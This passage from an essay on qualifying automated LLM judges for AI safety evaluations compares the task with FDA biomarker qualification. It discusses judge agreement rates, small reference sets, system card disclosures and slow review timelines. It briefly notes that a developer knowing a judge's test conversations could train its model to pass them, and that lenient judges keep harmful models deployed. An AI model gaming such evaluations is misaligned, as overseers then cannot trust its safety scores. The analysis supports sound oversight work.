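If the variance of the judges' scores (σ²) exceeds a limit, a person reviews the reply. On one prompt, a judge gave its own model's reply a 0 while another judge gave it a 1. Such a disagreement clearly needs human review, but this check can't detect errors that the judges share.

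The quarantine suspends the model being scored, not the judge. If the judge becomes more lenient, scores rise and a harmful model stays in production. If it becomes stricter, the software may suspend a good model. Evaluators could put the judge through the same four stages, using human labels in place of the judge's scores. GovLLM's software can already detect falling scores, but nobody has tested this feature on production data.

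The framework checks its judges against a reference set of 49 cases, each a prompt and a reply, with nine or ten cases for each of five criteria. Each case has four yes-or-no questions, with reference answers based on sources such as decisions by the French data protection authority. Experts have not yet validated these answers. The four judges agreed with the reference answers 51.5% to 69.1% of the time, averaged over three question orders.

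A set this small can expose a bad judge. One model scored 51.5% in all three question orders, which is consistent but barely better than chance. The set can also show that question order matters, because the judges answered the same questions about the same cases in each order.

The 49-case set is too small to qualify a judge for any one criterion. The margin of error on a single criterion is close to 30 percentage points either way, and even a judge that got all ten cases right would have a lower 95% confidence bound of only 74%. The set also can't support a close ranking. The best judge averaged 73.2% over two question orders but 69.1% over three, so it lost its "reliable" label, which required 70%. That change is well within the margin of error. A panel that gave each criterion to its best judge reached 72.6%, but this figure is probably too high because the same cases were used to choose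 the judges and to score the panel. Only four cases are in French, too few to draw conclusions about French conversations.

### What developers and public bodies disclose

Developers' system cards show why readers need to know how often a judge errs. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, which means fewer than five violations in 10,000 outputs. A judge with a specificity of 99.9% would raise about ten false alarms in the same 10,000. A judge that missed half of the violations would make the violation rate look half as high as it was.

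In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports a score of 0.868 for hateful content and attributes the low result to requests to translate such content, which don't violate its policy. The C-SafeQA benchmark counts some translations of this kind as unsafe, so a scorer's verdict depends on the policy behind it. OpenAI's disclosure is useful, but a developer has more reason to investigate a low score than a high one, so it should also check a random sample of passes.

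Official guidance from the International Network, whose members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, now says evaluators should validate a judge against human judgments on a representative sample, but it gives no minimum level of agreement. The Network also recommends keeping the judge's logs and checking it for bias, and suggests prediction-powered inference as one way to improve reliability. More importantly for safety work, the guidance excludes red-team tests, including tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and evaluations of how models tend to behave. Most safety endpoints that need a judge fall into these groups.

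The American guidance is also voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft, AI 800-2, until March 31, 2026, and the International Network's July document builds on that draft. According to the July document, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation with an unreliable judge would have difficulty meeting that standard, but the standard is too general to be used to determine when a judge passes.

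Researchers often leave out basic agreement figures too. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 (47%) reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so this percentage is not an estimate for the whole field. Caban also proposes requiring a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.80 for scores that decide deployment. This rule would be easy to audit, but like other fixed minimums it can reject good raters, because their alpha can fall far below 0.80 when harm is rare.

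### Who should grant the qualification?

A developer can qualify its own judge fastest because it has the transcripts, knows when a prompt changed, and can relabel a sample within days. But it also chooses the sample, the floor and how many times to try, and it wants the product to pass. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly run their detailed tests on their own models, and that changes in method make many results impossible to compare with those in earlier cards. He would like the companies to test each other's models.

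An outside evaluator can hold a sealed test set and record every attempt. Developers already cite outside testing. For example, Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that tests by the research group METR were consistent with its own assessment. Such tests examine the model. To qualify the developer's judge, an evaluator would also have to check it against human labels. Outside evaluators depend on developers for access and sometimes for income, so a developer could look for a lenient one, though publishing failed qualifications would make that harder.

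A public body could require the same evidence from everyone and publish it. FDA posts biomarker submissions in a public database, although Friends of Cancer Research wants the database to include more than executive summaries, along with the agency's questions to applicants. However, at a February 2026 meeting covered in AgencyIQ's *At Friends of Cancer Research meeting, excitement over novel cancer biomarkers*, former FDA official Tala Fakhouri said that small technology companies often stay away because they would have to disclose proprietary tools. A developer that knows a safety judge's test conversations can also train its model to pass them. The dossier should therefore include the use statement, the rubric, the error counts and the history of changes, but not the sealed test conversations.

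Dividing the work would make sense. The FDA qualifies a biomarker, not the method that measures it (*About Biomarkers and Qualification*). A public body could similarly approve the definition of fraud help, the labeling procedure and the floors, all of which should last for years. Independent evaluators would then test each version of a judge on sealed conversations. The developer would monitor the judge daily and report suspensions. No public body does this for safety judges now, and someone would have to pay for it.

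### Is qualification too slow for AI?

FDA's biomarker qualification program has been slow. According to Friends of Cancer Research, 61 biomarker projects had entered the program by July 2025. FDA had qualified only eight of them, about half had not progressed past the letter of intent, and applicants or the agency had withdrawn four after acceptance. AgencyIQ's *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities* gives a later total of 11 qualified biomarkers, including three that FDA qualified in November and December 2025. Before those three, FDA had last qualified a biomarker in 2018.

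| Stage | FDA's target for its review | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the letter of intent | 3 months | About 6 months |
| Applicant prepares the qualification plan | None | 32 months (47 for surrogate endpoints) |
| Review of the plan | 6 months | About 13 months |
| Review of the full package | 10 months | Too few cases for a useful figure |

The first three stages add up to roughly 51 months, so an applicant needs more than four years to reach the point of submitting the final evidence. The total is approximate because the figures come from different sets of projects. PathAI's qualification took more than five years. OpenAI went from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra in less than a year, so a judge that spent four years in review might depend on a model that no longer existed.

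Some of the delay comes from biology, since researchers may have to follow patients for years to learn whether a marker predicts their health. This is mostly not a problem for automated judges, because people can label a transcript as soon as it exists. FDA also causes some of the delay. Michael Montalto, formerly PathAI's chief scientific officer, told the February meeting that the program's lack of dedicated resources led to long gaps between stages, and that PathAI didn't know what validation FDA would accept. FDA's two reviews account for about 19 of the 51 months. An agency that qualifies AI judges could be just as slow if it had too few staff and unclear standards.

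Friends of Cancer Research proposes replacing the single decision with four tiers:

1. *Tool validation* shows that a test measures its target reliably.
2. *Exploratory recognition* adds early evidence that the biomarker is scientifically credible.
3. *Development qualification* supports defined uses, with riskier ones limited to specific drug programs.
4. *Full qualification* lets any developer rely on the biomarker within its context of use.

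Applicants could enter at whichever tier their evidence supported. Formal tiers would require Congress to amend section 507, according to Pink Sheet's *Tiered, Risk-Based Approach Could Increase US FDA Biomarker Qualification Utility*. A more modest change may come sooner, under a proposed agreement on the fees drug companies pay FDA. The agreement would have the agency apply lessons from its earlier qualification work, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) reports that it would cover fiscal years 2028 to 2032 and is due to reach Congress by January 15, 2027.

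Tiered qualification would suit a judge that at first assists human readers and only later scores alone. A developer might advertise the lowest tier as full qualification, so every published result should name the approved use.

Requalifying a judge can also be much faster than requalifying a biomarker, partly because a narrow use keeps each test small. When only the judge changes, evaluators can run the new version on conversations that people have already labeled, which may take an afternoon. When the assistant changes, evaluators need new labels, but only enough for a bridging study.

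Evaluators who keep reusing a sealed set will eventually pass a bad judge by luck. If ten judges have a true sensitivity exactly at the floor, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, assuming their errors are unrelated. Evaluators should therefore limit the number of attempts and regularly replace part of the set. Defining uses narrowly also increases the number of tests needed, and the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy warns that overly narrow contexts can fragment biomarker development. Evaluators could manage that many tests only by sharing rubrics, trained raters and software between them.

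The need for speed is therefore a good reason to avoid FDA's sequence of long reviews, but not to reject qualification for judges altogether. For a new harm with no agreed definition, writing a rubric and training raters will take weeks or months even under a fast scheme. In the meantime, people can score a smaller sample, and the developer can wait for their results before release.
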